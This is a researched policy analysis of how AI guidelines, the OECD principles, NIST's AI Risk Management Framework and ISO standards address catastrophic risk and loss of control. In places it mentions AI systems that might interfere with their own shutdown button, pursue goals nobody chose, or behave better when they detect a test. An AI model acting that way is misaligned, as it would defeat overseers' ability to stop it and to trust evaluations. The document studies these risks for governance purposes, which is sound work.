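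Some questions come closer to catastrophic risk. One is whether faults, attacks or misuse could damage human or societal safety. The electricity company in the earlier example could answer that its system might black out the region. Another is whether the organisation has a stop button or some other way to abort an operation safely. But a company can truthfully answer yes without considering whether the system might interfere with the button, which had worried IEEE's committee.

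ALTAI is also a voluntary self-assessment. The seven requirements had more influence, and the European Commission says that they and the concept of trustworthiness guided its later steps towards AI legislation.

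## The OECD principles and what surveys of AI guidelines found

IEEE and the EU's expert group wrote about superintelligence in their drafts, then published final versions with little or nothing on it. Many other organisations were also writing AI guidelines, and at least 84 sets existed by 2019. Several researchers compared them to see what they had in common.

Most of the guidelines focused on transparency, fairness and privacy. Only a few dealt with AGI or existential risk, contrary to the best-known claim on the subject, which is that none did.

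### What most guidelines had in common

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI. Companies wrote 19 of them and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States and the UK, and none came from an individual African or South American country. The researchers grouped related terms, such as "explainability" and "disclosure", into eleven principles. Transparency appeared most often, in 73 documents, and solidarity least often, in six.

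Two smaller surveys gave similar results. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard covered 36 documents, and Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) covered 22. In the table, Fjeld's figures come from a later review, *Worldwide AI ethics* by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), and Hagendorff's come from a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*.

| Theme | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Fjeld and colleagues (36) | Hagendorff (22) |
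|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% | 73% |
| Fairness | 81% | 100% | 82% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 71% | 97% | 77% |
| Safety, security or avoiding harm | 71% | 81% | 73% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% | 82% |
| Human control or oversight | No separate category | 69% | 54% |

The surveys used different counting rules, so small differences between the columns mean little. Hagendorff, for instance, counted a theme only if a document discussed it in at least a paragraph, except in guidelines so short that they contain only brief mentions.

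The rows on safety and human control are mostly not about catastrophic risk. Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines interpreted harm mainly as discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury. They cite only one source for harm to long-term social well-being and to infrastructure, probably IEEE's First Edition, whose introduction mentions both. A guideline may count under "human control" only for asking that a person review automated decisions, such as a bank's refusal of a loan.

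Jobin and colleagues had no heading for existential risk, so their survey can't show how many guidelines mentioned it. They would have put a warning about superintelligence under "safety" or "harm", the same as a warning about faulty brakes.

### The claim that no guideline discussed AGI

Hagendorff did look for omissions. He searched the web and several academic databases and checked the results against an inventory kept by AlgorithmWatch. He left out documents that were more than five years old or concerned only one country, with exceptions for texts from the EU, the United States and China. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019), in a preprint version that covered 21 guidelines, called it the "most striking" omission that none of them discussed "the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats".

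At least six documents on his own list did discuss AGI, superintelligence or existential risk:

- IEEE's first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) had a whole chapter on AGI and superintelligence.
- The Obama administration's report on the future of AI (2016) considered long-term concerns about superintelligent AI, and concluded that they should have little influence on current policy.
- The Asilomar AI Principles (2017), which came out of a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, call for efforts to plan for and mitigate "catastrophic or existential risks". They also call for strict controls on AI systems that improve themselves.
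- OpenAI's Charter (2018) is about AGI from beginning to end, and expresses concern about a race that leaves no time for safety precautions.
- The Beijing AI Principles (2019) encourage research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence.
- The EU expert group's guidelines had a passage on self-improving AGI in the draft of December 2018. Hagendorff dates his copy to 2018, so he probably read that draft.

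His counting rule doesn't explain the discrepancy, because IEEE's chapter was seven pages long, and the Asilomar Principles and OpenAI's Charter are short enough to fall under his exception for brief texts. The word "malevolent" may explain some of it, since people who worry about AGI mostly fear a system with badly chosen goals, not a malicious one. But the Asilomar Principles explicitly mention existential risks.

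In the published version, Hagendorff dropped the phrase "most striking". He saw no good reason for guidelines to ignore political abuse of AI or its hidden social and ecological harms, but he thought they could justifiably leave out AGI and machine consciousness, which he called "purely speculative". He conceded that much of the AI community took the danger from AGI seriously, so guidelines could at least discuss whether to prohibit some lines of research. He still wrote that the guidelines did not discuss AGI, and Corrêa and colleagues later listed the lack of discussion of long-term risks among his conclusions.

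Six of the 22 guidelines mentioned catastrophic risk, so the omission was less complete than Hagendorff's readers would think. But few of the six would have helped an ordinary company. The Future of Life Institute and OpenAI were already concerned with advanced AI and wrote largely for people who shared that concern. The White House report raised the subject mainly to set it aside. IEEE and the EU group later removed or shortened their passages. A hospital or bank looking for guidance in 2020 would have found plenty on bias but almost nothing on loss of control.

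In a broader survey, Corrêa and colleagues collected 200 documents from 37 countries and sorted them by whether their authors were worried about short-term problems, long-term problems or both. Misaligned AGI and existential risk counted as long-term. However, the "both" category also included documents about autonomous weapons, job losses and environmental sustainability, so a guideline that mentions the energy use of data centres could be in the same category as one that warns of human extinction. The categories are therefore too coarse to show how many guidelines dealt with catastrophic risk.

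### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD's Recommendation on AI is probably the most influential text in these surveys. According to the OECD, G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it in June 2019. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reports that 47 jurisdictions now endorse the Recommendation. It isn't legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to follow it. It contains five principles for everyone who builds or operates AI and five recommendations to governments.

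A group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities did the preparatory work for the OECD principles in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. Government delegates on the OECD's digital policy committee then finalized the text, and the OECD's Council adopted it on May 22, 2019.

The 2019 principle on safety had three parts:

1. AI systems should work properly and pose no "unreasonable safety risk" throughout their lives, whether people use them normally, misuse them in foreseeable ways, or run them in other adverse conditions.
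2. The people responsible should be able to trace the data, processes and decisions behind a system, so that they can analyse its results.
3. They should manage risks continuously at every stage, including risks to privacy, digital security and safety, and the risk of bias.

The principle doesn't mention catastrophic risk, but it doesn't exclude it either. If the electricity company's AI system could black out a region for three weeks, that is plainly a safety risk. The principle also leaves open who decides what is "unreasonable". In practice, the company would decide unless a regulator stepped in.

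The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system was also narrower than it looked. It described a machine-based system that works towards "human-defined objectives". That covers the badly specified objectives that worried IEEE's committee, but it fits less well with systems that, during training, pick up goals nobody chose, one of the main ways researchers expect loss of control to happen. In November 2023, the OECD changed the definition to cover "explicit or implicit objectives". The stated purpose was to keep the definition technically accurate, including for generative AI, so any benefit for the treatment of loss of control seems to have been incidental.

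In May 2024, the OECD revised the principles. The safety principle now calls for mechanisms for people to safely "override, repair, and/or decommission" an AI system if it risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. This is the closest the OECD comes to addressing loss of control. Including undesired behaviour is useful because an operator can act on it before anyone gets hurt. Another principle now covers risks from uses outside a system's intended purpose, which matters for general-purpose models.

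Under the new wording, however, the mechanisms need only be in place "as appropriate", which again leaves much to the organisation. Like the EU group's question about a stop button, the principle does not mention systems that might interfere with their own shutdown.

When the OECD announced the revision, it named bias, disinformation and the distortion of public debate and markets as harms that were already happening. Loss of control does not seem to have been the main reason for the revision.

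### Singapore, the US Government Accountability Office and Microsoft

Principles are brief, so they may omit a topic for lack of space. Three longer documents from 2020 to 2022, written for people who ran AI systems, had room to discuss severe risks.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework*, whose second edition came out in January 2020, is a voluntary guide for companies. A company using it judges how likely an AI decision is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be, then decides how closely a person should supervise the system. An online shop that recommends food products, for example, can let the system run by itself. For safety-critical systems, the framework advises that a person should be able to take control, or to shut the system down safely if control isn't possible. The OECD added something similar four years later. The Singapore method covers harm to individuals from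 particular decisions but has no step for assessing harm to a society.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an accountability framework in June 2021. Its four parts cover governance, data, performance and monitoring, and each contains questions for managers and procedures for auditors. An auditor would check, for example, whether an agency has set limits on how far a system's performance may drift before someone intervenes. That check could catch a system that is slowly getting worse, but not necessarily a very capable one that performs well while doing something its operators don't want.

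Microsoft wrote its Responsible AI Standard for its own product teams and published the second version in June 2022. Teams must assess the impact of each system, and a use triggers an additional review if it could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The injury trigger covers both a system that could break someone's arm and one that could kill a million people, and the standard sets no higher tier for catastrophes. Microsoft almost certainly knew about AGI, since it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 to help build it.

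All three documents include measures that would help against loss of control, such as monitoring, human supervision and plans for failure. But they don't prompt readers to ask whether a system might defeat those measures, or how bad the result could be for people far beyond its users.

### Measuring coverage with a list of risks

The early surveys mostly took their categories from the guidelines, so they were better at finding common themes than omissions. More recently, researchers have started with a list of risks and checked each document against it.

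The MIT AI Risk Repository is one such list, which researchers compiled from existing frameworks for classifying AI risks. The frameworks covered 34% of its 23 kinds of risk on average, and the fullest covered 70%, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. A company that builds its risk register from only one framework will probably miss some risks.

Researchers at MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) then applied the list to AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, standards and policies. After five language models and six human reviewers classified the same six documents, the researchers used the best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify more than 950 documents, as described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*.

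*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used these classifications to study 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. It scored each document's coverage of each risk as no mention, a brief mention, or "good coverage", which usually meant at least a paragraph with specific measures. The table shows a selection.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
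|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 (38%) | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 (6%) | 2 |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 9 (1%) | 1 |

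The row closest to loss of control is the one on AI pursuing its own goals, which 646 of the 684 documents (94%) do not cover. The share that omits loss of control itself may be higher, because the category includes any system that acts against its designers' or users' goals, even if people could easily stop it.

The 94% figure overstates the neglect, partly because many of the documents are narrow. One is a section of a bill about research fellowships in hydrology at the National Weather Service, and its drafters had no reason to discuss runaway AI. By the same measure, 87% of the documents have nothing on unfair discrimination, even though it is a widely discussed subject. The count also includes bills that never passed, and it gives a minor provision the same weight as a major executive order. It is more informative to compare risks within the federal documents, which mention security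 weaknesses almost nine times as often as AI pursuing its own goals.

More documents, 123, cover dangerous capabilities. This category includes abilities that could lead to mass harm, such as weapons development and cyberattacks, whether the cause is a malicious person or the AI system itself. US officials seem to have been more willing to write about people misusing a powerful model than about the model acting against people's wishes. A separate category for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm has 112 documents, but the study's appendix pairs that heading with a description of fraud, so it is unclear which risk the number refers to.

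The classifications contain errors in both directions. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain* warns that the language model tends to credit documents with too much coverage when they contain general language about governance. A systematic check of the model's accuracy was still under way, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance*. The model can also miss coverage because AGORA's texts are sometimes incomplete. AGORA's copy of the AI framework that NIST (2023) published leaves out the chapter on framing risk, where NIST lists catastrophic risks among the grounds for stopping development. A model that read only this copy would have missed that passage. AGORA also leaves out most general laws that affect AI but don't mention it, and most of its documents are American, so the numbers are weak evidence about other countries.

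The choice of documents can reverse the result. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates 21 prominent laws, frameworks and company policies on a scale from 0 to 3. Alignment and control, the category that includes loss of control, had the highest average of the eight categories. But the 21 documents were chosen partly for their relevance to frontier AI, and the average was only 1.04, where 1 means that a document mentions a risk without providing for any measures against it. The voluntary policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored highest in this category, at 2.3 each, while the EU AI Act, which is binding, scored 1.3.

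## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, 2021 to 2023

NIST released a concept paper and two drafts before publishing its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and it posted the public's comments online. Readers can therefore follow a single idea from proposal to final text, which is much harder with the OECD principles.

In 2021, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the Asilomar AI Principles, proposed that organisations should prepare for AI disasters that are unlikely but very severe. NIST adopted the proposal that December and dropped it in March 2022. In August 2022, NIST brought part of it back as advice to stop work on a system where catastrophic risks are present. The advice is still in the final version of the framework, but each organisation judges for itself whether it applies.

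### Congress's mandate and the four functions

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST asked for public comment in July 2021 and held three workshops over the next 15 months. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) promised a voluntary framework with a "catalog of outcomes and approaches" instead of requirements that everyone must meet. By the second draft, NIST had added "pro-innovation" to the list of qualities it was aiming for.

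NIST divided the work into four functions. The electricity company from the earlier example, which wants an AI system to switch parts of the grid on and off, might use them like this:

- Map: staff describe what the system is for and where it will run, then list the risks. They would note which switches it can reach and who would suffer if it failed.
- Measure: they analyse the listed risks, with numbers where possible, such as how often the system is likely to trip the wrong switch.
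- Manage: they rank the risks and decide what to do about each one. They can avoid it, reduce it, share it, pass it on or accept it.
- Govern: managers assign roles and set policies so that the other three functions keep going for as long as the system runs.

The framework's functions roughly match the steps of ISO 31000, so a risk that nobody lists under Map is likely to be left out of the other functions. NIST tried to limit this problem by asking organisations to keep watching for risks they had not listed at the start, which works best for risks that give some warning.

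NIST also chose not to prescribe how much risk is too much. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) explains that acceptable risk depends heavily on context and that organisations have different priorities and resources. This is sensible for most uses, since a film recommender and a reactor control system should not share a threshold. But in a catastrophe, most of the victims would be outside the organisation and may have had little say in the risk tolerance it chose.

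### What the Future of Life Institute asked for

In the first of ten comments in its *Response to the request for Information*, the Future of Life Institute asked NIST to address effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact", including catastrophic and even existential risks.

One was to add up small risks across everyone a system affects. The institute's example was a social media algorithm that radicalises 0.1% of its users. A company that tried the algorithm on a thousand people might see one case and think little of it, but among a billion users there would be a million. Driverless cars pose a similar problem if they fail only in rare conditions that are hard to reproduce in training.

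The other was alignment, which means making sure that an AI system pursues what people intended. The institute warned that powerful misaligned systems might "even endanger the sustainability of human life". It cited AI researchers and the White House budget office, which had told federal agencies that an AI system might pursue its goals in ways humans had not originally intended. The institute suggested that NIST develop standards for designing a system's incentives, and that organisations monitor general systems after release for early signs of trouble.

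The institute also argued that calculating a system's risk shouldn't require knowing how people will use it, because a general-purpose system has no single use. It objected to a remark in NIST's request for information that some aspects of trustworthiness might not be "sufficiently developed" for the first edition. This wording alarmed the institute, which considered it highly subjective. Experts still disagreed about catastrophic AI risk, so NIST could easily have put it off as not sufficiently developed.

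### The concept paper of December 2021

NIST took much of its passage on catastrophic risk directly from the institute's letter.

| | Future of Life Institute, 2021 | NIST, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What might happen | "catastrophic or even existential risks to society" | "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks to society" |
| What to do about unlikely events | "an emphasis on managing the aggregate risks" | The same words |
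| Which systems need alignment | "evermore powerful advanced or general AI systems" | "ever more powerful advanced AI systems" |
| How firmly | NIST's framework "should incorporate" both | People tackling such scenarios "should consider" both |

NIST dropped the references to existential risk and to general AI and softened the advice slightly, but it kept the substance. It featured this prominently in the overview as an example of the "unique challenges" of managing AI risk. NIST attached no warning like the one in the EU expert group's draft three years earlier, which had called similar concerns "highly controversial".

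However, the passage was only two sentences in an eight-page paper, and NIST did not build it into the four functions. Map included a prompt to list harms "from individual, organizational, and societal perspectives", but nothing about unlikely disasters or alignment. NIST was accepting comments until January 25, 2022, and could still have developed the idea in the next draft.

### The draft of March 2022

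The initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) came out on March 17 without the passage. NIST still included "large scale harms to the financial system or global supply chain" among its examples of harm, and it asked organisations to be mindful of wider risks to society. Under safety, it recommended being able to shut down or modify a misbehaving system quickly.

NIST also wrote that when a system crossed a threshold of unacceptable risk, the question was whether anyone should design, develop or deploy it "at all". But NIST left the thresholds to system owners, organisations, industries, communities or regulators, and gave no example of a risk that would cross one.

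One sentence in the draft may be a remnant of the missing passage. NIST wrote that some risks have "a low probability in the short term" but "a high likelihood for adverse impacts". Read literally, this makes little sense, because a risk with a low probability is unlikely to have any impact. The institute had written "low probability, high consequence", which is clear, and someone may have shortened the original without fully understanding it.

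Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade raised a different problem in his notes on the draft, which advised organisations to fold AI risk into their enterprise risk management. He pointed out that companies design those programmes to find risks to the company, so anyone who entered AI risks in an existing register would probably record only the potential harm to the company and ignore effects on people and society. NIST kept the advice in later versions.

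### The campaign to restore the passage

At least three groups, including the Future of Life Institute itself, noticed the cut and asked NIST to reverse it. *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), written on behalf of six researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, quoted the deleted sentences in full and suggested where to put them. In *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Schuett and Anderljung (2022) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, called catastrophic risk to society the most important thing missing from the draft.

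Both the Berkeley group and GovAI argued from precedent. The top of the impact scale in NIST's older guide to assessing the risks of information systems includes a "catastrophic adverse effect" on individuals, organisations or the nation, so NIST could hardly object that the word was too alarming for official guidance. But under the definition that Schuett and Anderljung quote, an effect can be "severe or catastrophic" if an organisation suffers a major financial loss, or if people die, with no minimum number of deaths. NIST's use of the word therefore didn't necessarily mean that it had accepted the idea of harm on the scale of a society.

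A better argument concerned timing. NIST's March draft described the framework as responding to new risks as they emerge, instead of listing all known risks in advance. Barrett and colleagues agreed that adapting is often wise under uncertainty, but they considered it inadequate for a known hazard with catastrophic and irreversible effects, because nobody could learn from the first accident and do better next time. They also reported that Richard Mallah told NIST's second workshop that dealing with a risk early costs less than dealing with it late, much as IEEE's superintelligence committee had argued when he co-led it.

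The groups also explained that general-purpose models made the subject more urgent because companies that build on the same model all inherit its flaws. Barrett and colleagues gave the example of one weakness causing failures in several high-stakes fields at once. Each company would see only its own small share of the risk, so all of them could assess it carefully and still miss the total.

In its letter, the Future of Life Institute's *First Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, the institute went further than asking for the old words back. It listed several ways in which small risks can build up. For example, a yearly chance of disaster of 1% may look tolerable, but over ten years it comes to almost 10%. The institute also wanted NIST to do three things:

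- name a class of risks that call for much stronger safety measures or a ban, as a German government commission on data ethics had done
- give clear guidance on when an organisation should stop development or hold back a system
- ask organisations to write down how they weigh a system's benefits against its risks, so that they have less incentive to under-report the risks

Under the first two proposals, NIST would have had to make some of the judgements that it had left to organisations.

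In its *Comments on the March 17, 2022 Initial Draft*, OpenAI also urged NIST to make alignment with human values and intentions one of its guiding principles, and warned that the risks from alignment failures could become substantial as systems grew more powerful. Schuett and Anderljung asked for the same principle and suggested applying it by aligning a system with what its users or operators intend. They thought most organisations could at least try to do this, whereas aligning a system with human values in general would be harder to turn into instructions.

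GovAI also foresaw that some organisations might use the framework "in a box-ticking fashion", particularly for unlikely but severe risks. It recommended internal audits to check whether the framework was improving how an organisation managed risk. Audits would help where staff were careless, but would help less where senior managers preferred not to know what the audits found.

### The advice to stop, August 2022 and January 2023

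The second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), published on August 18, added a sentence on risk tolerance but did not restore the passage. NIST wrote that in some cases where a system presents the highest risk, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the risks can be sufficiently mitigated. These are cases where negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already happening, or "catastrophic risks are present".

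This partly answered the institute's request for guidance on when to stop, and the timing suggests that the spring comments had some effect. NIST had also considered stopping from the beginning, when its concept paper listed decisions to stop development or not to deploy among the possible results of Map. In March it added the question of whether to build some systems at all. In August it connected stopping to catastrophe for the first time.

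UC Berkeley researchers quoted the sentence in their *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), asked NIST to keep it, and said they believed there was broad agreement on giving such cases priority. NIST kept the sentence, but the final wording, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Five Takeaways from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, differs in three places.

| | August 2022 | January 2023 |
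|---|---|---|
| When the advice applies | "In some cases" | "In cases" |
| What kind of system | One that presents "the highest risk" | One that presents "unacceptable risk levels", "such as where" one of the three situations exists |
| When work can resume | Once people have sufficiently "mitigated" the risks | Once people have sufficiently "managed" them |

The first two changes make the advice somewhat stronger. The phrase "some cases" allowed a company to say that its own case was not one of them. In the final version, NIST also presents catastrophic risk as an example of an unacceptable level of risk. This is close to setting a limit on risk tolerance, although NIST says the framework does not prescribe one.

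The third change weakens it. In NIST's vocabulary, managing a risk can mean mitigating, transferring or accepting it. On a literal reading, a developer could buy insurance against a catastrophe, declare the risk managed and resume work. NIST almost certainly did not intend this, and the word "sufficiently" is evidence against that reading. But a company that wanted to continue could justify doing so more easily under the later wording.

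NIST's concept paper of December 2021 had asked people to look for unlikely, far-off disasters and to think about alignment before systems became more powerful. The sentence on stopping applies only after somebody has found a catastrophic risk. The EU's expert group had wanted organisations to keep long-term dangers in view and had left treatment for later, whereas NIST ended up with a drastic treatment and little help in finding the risk.

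Alignment did not return as a separate challenge. The four challenges in the final version are measuring risk, setting a tolerance, ranking risks, and fitting all this into an organisation. NIST does write that responsible practices can help "align the decisions" people make about AI systems with their aims and values, but the institute had been worried about how the systems themselves would behave.

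Traces of the original passage survived in another form. The institute had singled out effects that are long-term, improbable, systemic and severe, and NIST's concept paper gave these as an example of what makes AI risk unusual. In the second draft and the final version, NIST paired each adjective with its opposite, saying that AI risks, like those of other technologies, can be long-term or short-term, improbable or likely, systemic or localized, and severe or mild. This is true of almost any risk, so the passage no longer draws attention to catastrophes.

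Two less noticeable edits were more helpful. In March, NIST defined risk by its effect on individuals, groups, communities, systems, processes or organisations. In August, it added society, the environment and the planet to the list of those that could be harmed. Between August and January, NIST also deleted "human-defined" from its description of the objectives that AI systems pursue, so the description can also cover goals nobody chose. The OECD made a similar change ten months later. It is unclear whether anyone at NIST had loss of control in mind.

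### What the sentence requires of an organisation

Suppose a company's tests suggest that its new model could help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus. The company follows NIST's framework and wants to know whether it has to stop.

Its managers first have to decide whether this is a catastrophic risk. NIST does not define the term by a number of deaths or an amount of damage, but California's lawmakers later did in Senate Bill 53. The managers then have to decide whether the risk is "present". A risk is a possibility, so in one sense it is present as soon as the model exists, however unlikely the harm. If NIST meant that, the developers of the most capable models would probably have to stop at once. If it meant a substantial probability, the managers have to decide what counts as substantial. If they do stop, they also have to decide when they have managed the risk well enough to start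 again.

At each of these points, the people making the judgement work for the company that would lose money by stopping, and nobody outside the company has to check their answers. In the March draft, NIST warned against using the framework to certify AI systems.

The sentence still matters, however, because without it a company could acknowledge a catastrophic risk, declare a large appetite for risk, and carry on while truthfully claiming to follow NIST. The sentence makes that claim hard to defend. An engineer who wants to delay a release can cite the sentence in a meeting, and a journalist or a court can ask why the company ignored it.

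But this gives the company a reason not to acknowledge the risk. If staff write "catastrophic" in the risk register, they may have to stop work, but if they write "severe but unlikely", they can continue. The institute had asked NIST to reduce this kind of incentive by having organisations document how they weigh benefits against risks. NIST does ask for documentation, but the people who write it can still choose the milder wording.

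NIST acknowledged that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where people have not worked out how to set a risk tolerance. Catastrophic risk from advanced AI is probably the clearest example, since there is no accident record to learn from and experts disagree widely about the probabilities.

A legislature could give the advice more force. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*, published after the framework, noted that some people already saw NIST's standards work as a possible basis for regulation. But a law that only required companies to follow the framework would still leave the key judgements to the companies. To change that, lawmakers would have to define a catastrophic risk or give someone outside the company the power to make those judgements.

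### Whether industry asked for the cut

The order of events makes it hard to show that technology companies persuaded NIST to drop the passage on catastrophic risk. NIST cut the passage between December 13, 2021 and March 17, 2022. Letters about the March draft came too late to have caused the cut, so they can only show whether companies welcomed it.

About 90 organisations and individuals commented on that draft, according to NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). They included Google, IBM, Microsoft, the Recording Industry Association of America and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. Two large trade groups described businesses' concerns in some detail, and neither asked NIST to leave out catastrophic risk.

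The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents large technology companies, came closest. ITI (2022) argued in April that people were still learning what the risks of AI were and how to measure them. It wanted NIST to state that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is high or infinite, and that missing data is not a "justification for halting all use or development of a technology". NIST's second draft advised stopping where catastrophic risks are present. ITI repeated its points after that draft without mentioning this advice.

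ITI's point is reasonable for ordinary products, because companies could hardly introduce anything new if missing data were enough to stop work. But it applies poorly to catastrophes, since nobody can collect data on the end of a society and then decide whether to prevent it. An organisation that waits for good measurements will therefore not act on this kind of risk.

NIST adopted a more balanced form of the point in the final version, writing that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that a system "necessarily poses either a high or low risk". So a company can't treat missing data as proof of either danger or safety.

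Most of ITI's other requests had little to do with catastrophe. It wanted a separate function for responding to incidents, and closer agreement with international standards such as ISO/IEC 23894. Some requests might have helped address catastrophic risk, such as those asking NIST to pay more attention to foreseeable unintended uses and to develop criteria that organisations could use to judge how risky a system is. ITI had been asking for several of these changes since the concept paper. Its April letter listed earlier requests but did not include the removal of catastrophic risk among them.

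The other trade group, the US Chamber of Commerce, cared more about who would decide how much risk was acceptable. In its *C TEC RFI RMF Initial Draft* (2022), the Chamber strongly agreed that organisations should define their own risk thresholds, and urged NIST not to "stray too far and make policy judgments". It also supported being able to deactivate systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use, and suggested a contingency plan to keep services running. In its *CTEC RFI Response RMF 9 29 22* (2022), it asked NIST to compare AI systems with the human processes they replace, not with "vague AI-related risks without meaningful context".

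The context suggests that the Chamber's remarks about vague risks referred to everyday uses such as hiring and lending, though the writer may have had catastrophic risk in mind. Comparing AI with people makes sense for these everyday uses, because human decisions can be biased too. The comparison offers no guidance on loss of control, because no human process has a comparable failure. NIST included the idea of a human baseline in the final version but noted that it is hard to apply, because AI systems perform tasks differently from people.

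One unsigned set of comments on the second draft complained of an "alarmist tone" in the claim that AI could spread bias at a speed and scale far beyond traditional discrimination. The writers also proposed a new paragraph on low-risk uses directly before the paragraph with the advice to stop, but they did not ask NIST to change that advice.

Industry was clearly not united behind the cut, since OpenAI asked for more on alignment. NIST also left risk tolerance to organisations, which mattered at least as much. The trade groups wanted this, though NIST may have been going to do so anyway. It limits what the advice to stop can achieve, and the Chamber had no need to fight a sentence about catastrophic risk if its members would decide when it applied.

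NIST's reason for removing the passage does not appear in the drafts or in these comments. A company or an official may have objected in private or in one of the other letters. NIST may have decided that the subject was not "sufficiently developed", as the Future of Life Institute had feared. Or it may have cut the passage without making any decision about catastrophic risk. NIST rewrote the whole overview between December and March, and the garbled sentence about low probability looks more like hasty editing than suppression. NIST also brought back the word "catastrophic" five months later, which it probably would not have done if it had been determined to avoid the subject.

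An innocent explanation is more plausible because NIST often borrowed wording from commenters with very different interests. The final version contains a phrase from ITI about the lack of consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods", and another from the Berkeley group about "identifying and tracking emergent risks". The institute's sentences may have entered the concept paper in the same way, because they were clear and ready to use. If so, their presence in December 2021 and absence in March are weak evidence that NIST first made catastrophic risk a priority and then turned against the subject.

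### The Berkeley group's own guidance

In June 2022, between NIST's two drafts, some of the Berkeley researchers published *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), a supplement on AI risks with very high or catastrophic consequences for society. They assumed that NIST might lack the resources to cover the subject in depth. They revised the guidance in February 2023, a month after NIST released the final framework.

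In their comments on the second draft, the researchers drew on their guidance to propose additions to the Playbook, an online companion NIST was writing that suggests actions for each part of the framework's four functions. One was to ask, during Map, what "unintended perverse or adverse behaviors" a system's objectives might encourage. For instance, if the electricity company told its system to minimise the number of outages, the system might leave a district dark for a week, because restoring power would risk a second outage. By asking this question, a company would consider alignment in an ordinary risk assessment, without anyone needing a view on superintelligence.

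They also wanted organisations to list possible misuses of a system, and other uses beyond the intended ones. NIST often wrote as if each system had a single purpose or task, and UC Berkeley advised using the plural throughout, since a reader assessing a general-purpose model might otherwise stop at the first use that came to mind. UC Berkeley also objected to a change between the drafts. In March, NIST had advised organisations to measure and respond to all the risks they had listed, but in August only to "the most significant" ones. The researchers feared that organisations would ignore the rest. An unlikely catastrophe could easily be among them if staff looked mainly at its probability.

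The guidance gave organisations a method that NIST's text lacked, but it did not have NIST's authority. A company could follow the whole official framework without opening the guidance. NIST later addressed general-purpose models in profiles, which supplement the framework for particular technologies and uses.

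## The ISO standards and company risk management

A company can have an outside auditor certify that its management of AI meets ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the IEC published in December 2023. NIST's framework has no such certification. ISO and the IEC have also published guidance on managing AI risk (ISO/IEC 23894, February 2023) and on assessing how AI systems affect people and societies (ISO/IEC 42005, May 2025).

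ISO/IEC 42001 can cover catastrophic risk, because it requires a company to consider how its AI systems could affect society. But the company decides which of its activities to include, what it wants to achieve and how much risk it will accept. It can probably leave catastrophic risk out and still pass an audit.

### ISO/IEC 23894 and its list of risks

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) supplements ISO 31000. It keeps the same clauses in the same order and adds advice on AI where the committee saw a need. The committee added nothing to three of ISO 31000's eight principles, including the one that calls for a structured and comprehensive approach.

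Some of the new advice suits unprecedented dangers. The committee warned that historical information about AI can be limited, and advised developers to track how other people use their systems. It also wanted organisations to look for previously unknown risks and follow new AI research, though it described research findings only as "opportunities for improvement". Research can also provide reasons to delay a system, such as evidence that a model behaves better when it detects a test.

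The committee mentioned risks to "individuals and societies" as well as to the organisation. It left the organisation's governing body, usually the board in a company, to decide how much risk to accept overall.

Two annexes give organisations a starting point. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute, one annex has eleven objectives: accountability, AI expertise, good training and test data, environmental impact, fairness, maintainability, privacy, robustness, safety, security, and transparency. The other has seven sources of risk, which also appear in ISO/IEC 42001 with short explanations:

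- complex environments, such as the roads that a driverless car has to handle
- lack of transparency
- the level of automation
- machine learning, for example poor or deliberately corrupted training data
- hardware faults
- problems during a system's life, such as design flaws or neglected maintenance
- technology that is too new for people to know its limits, or so familiar that they become complacent

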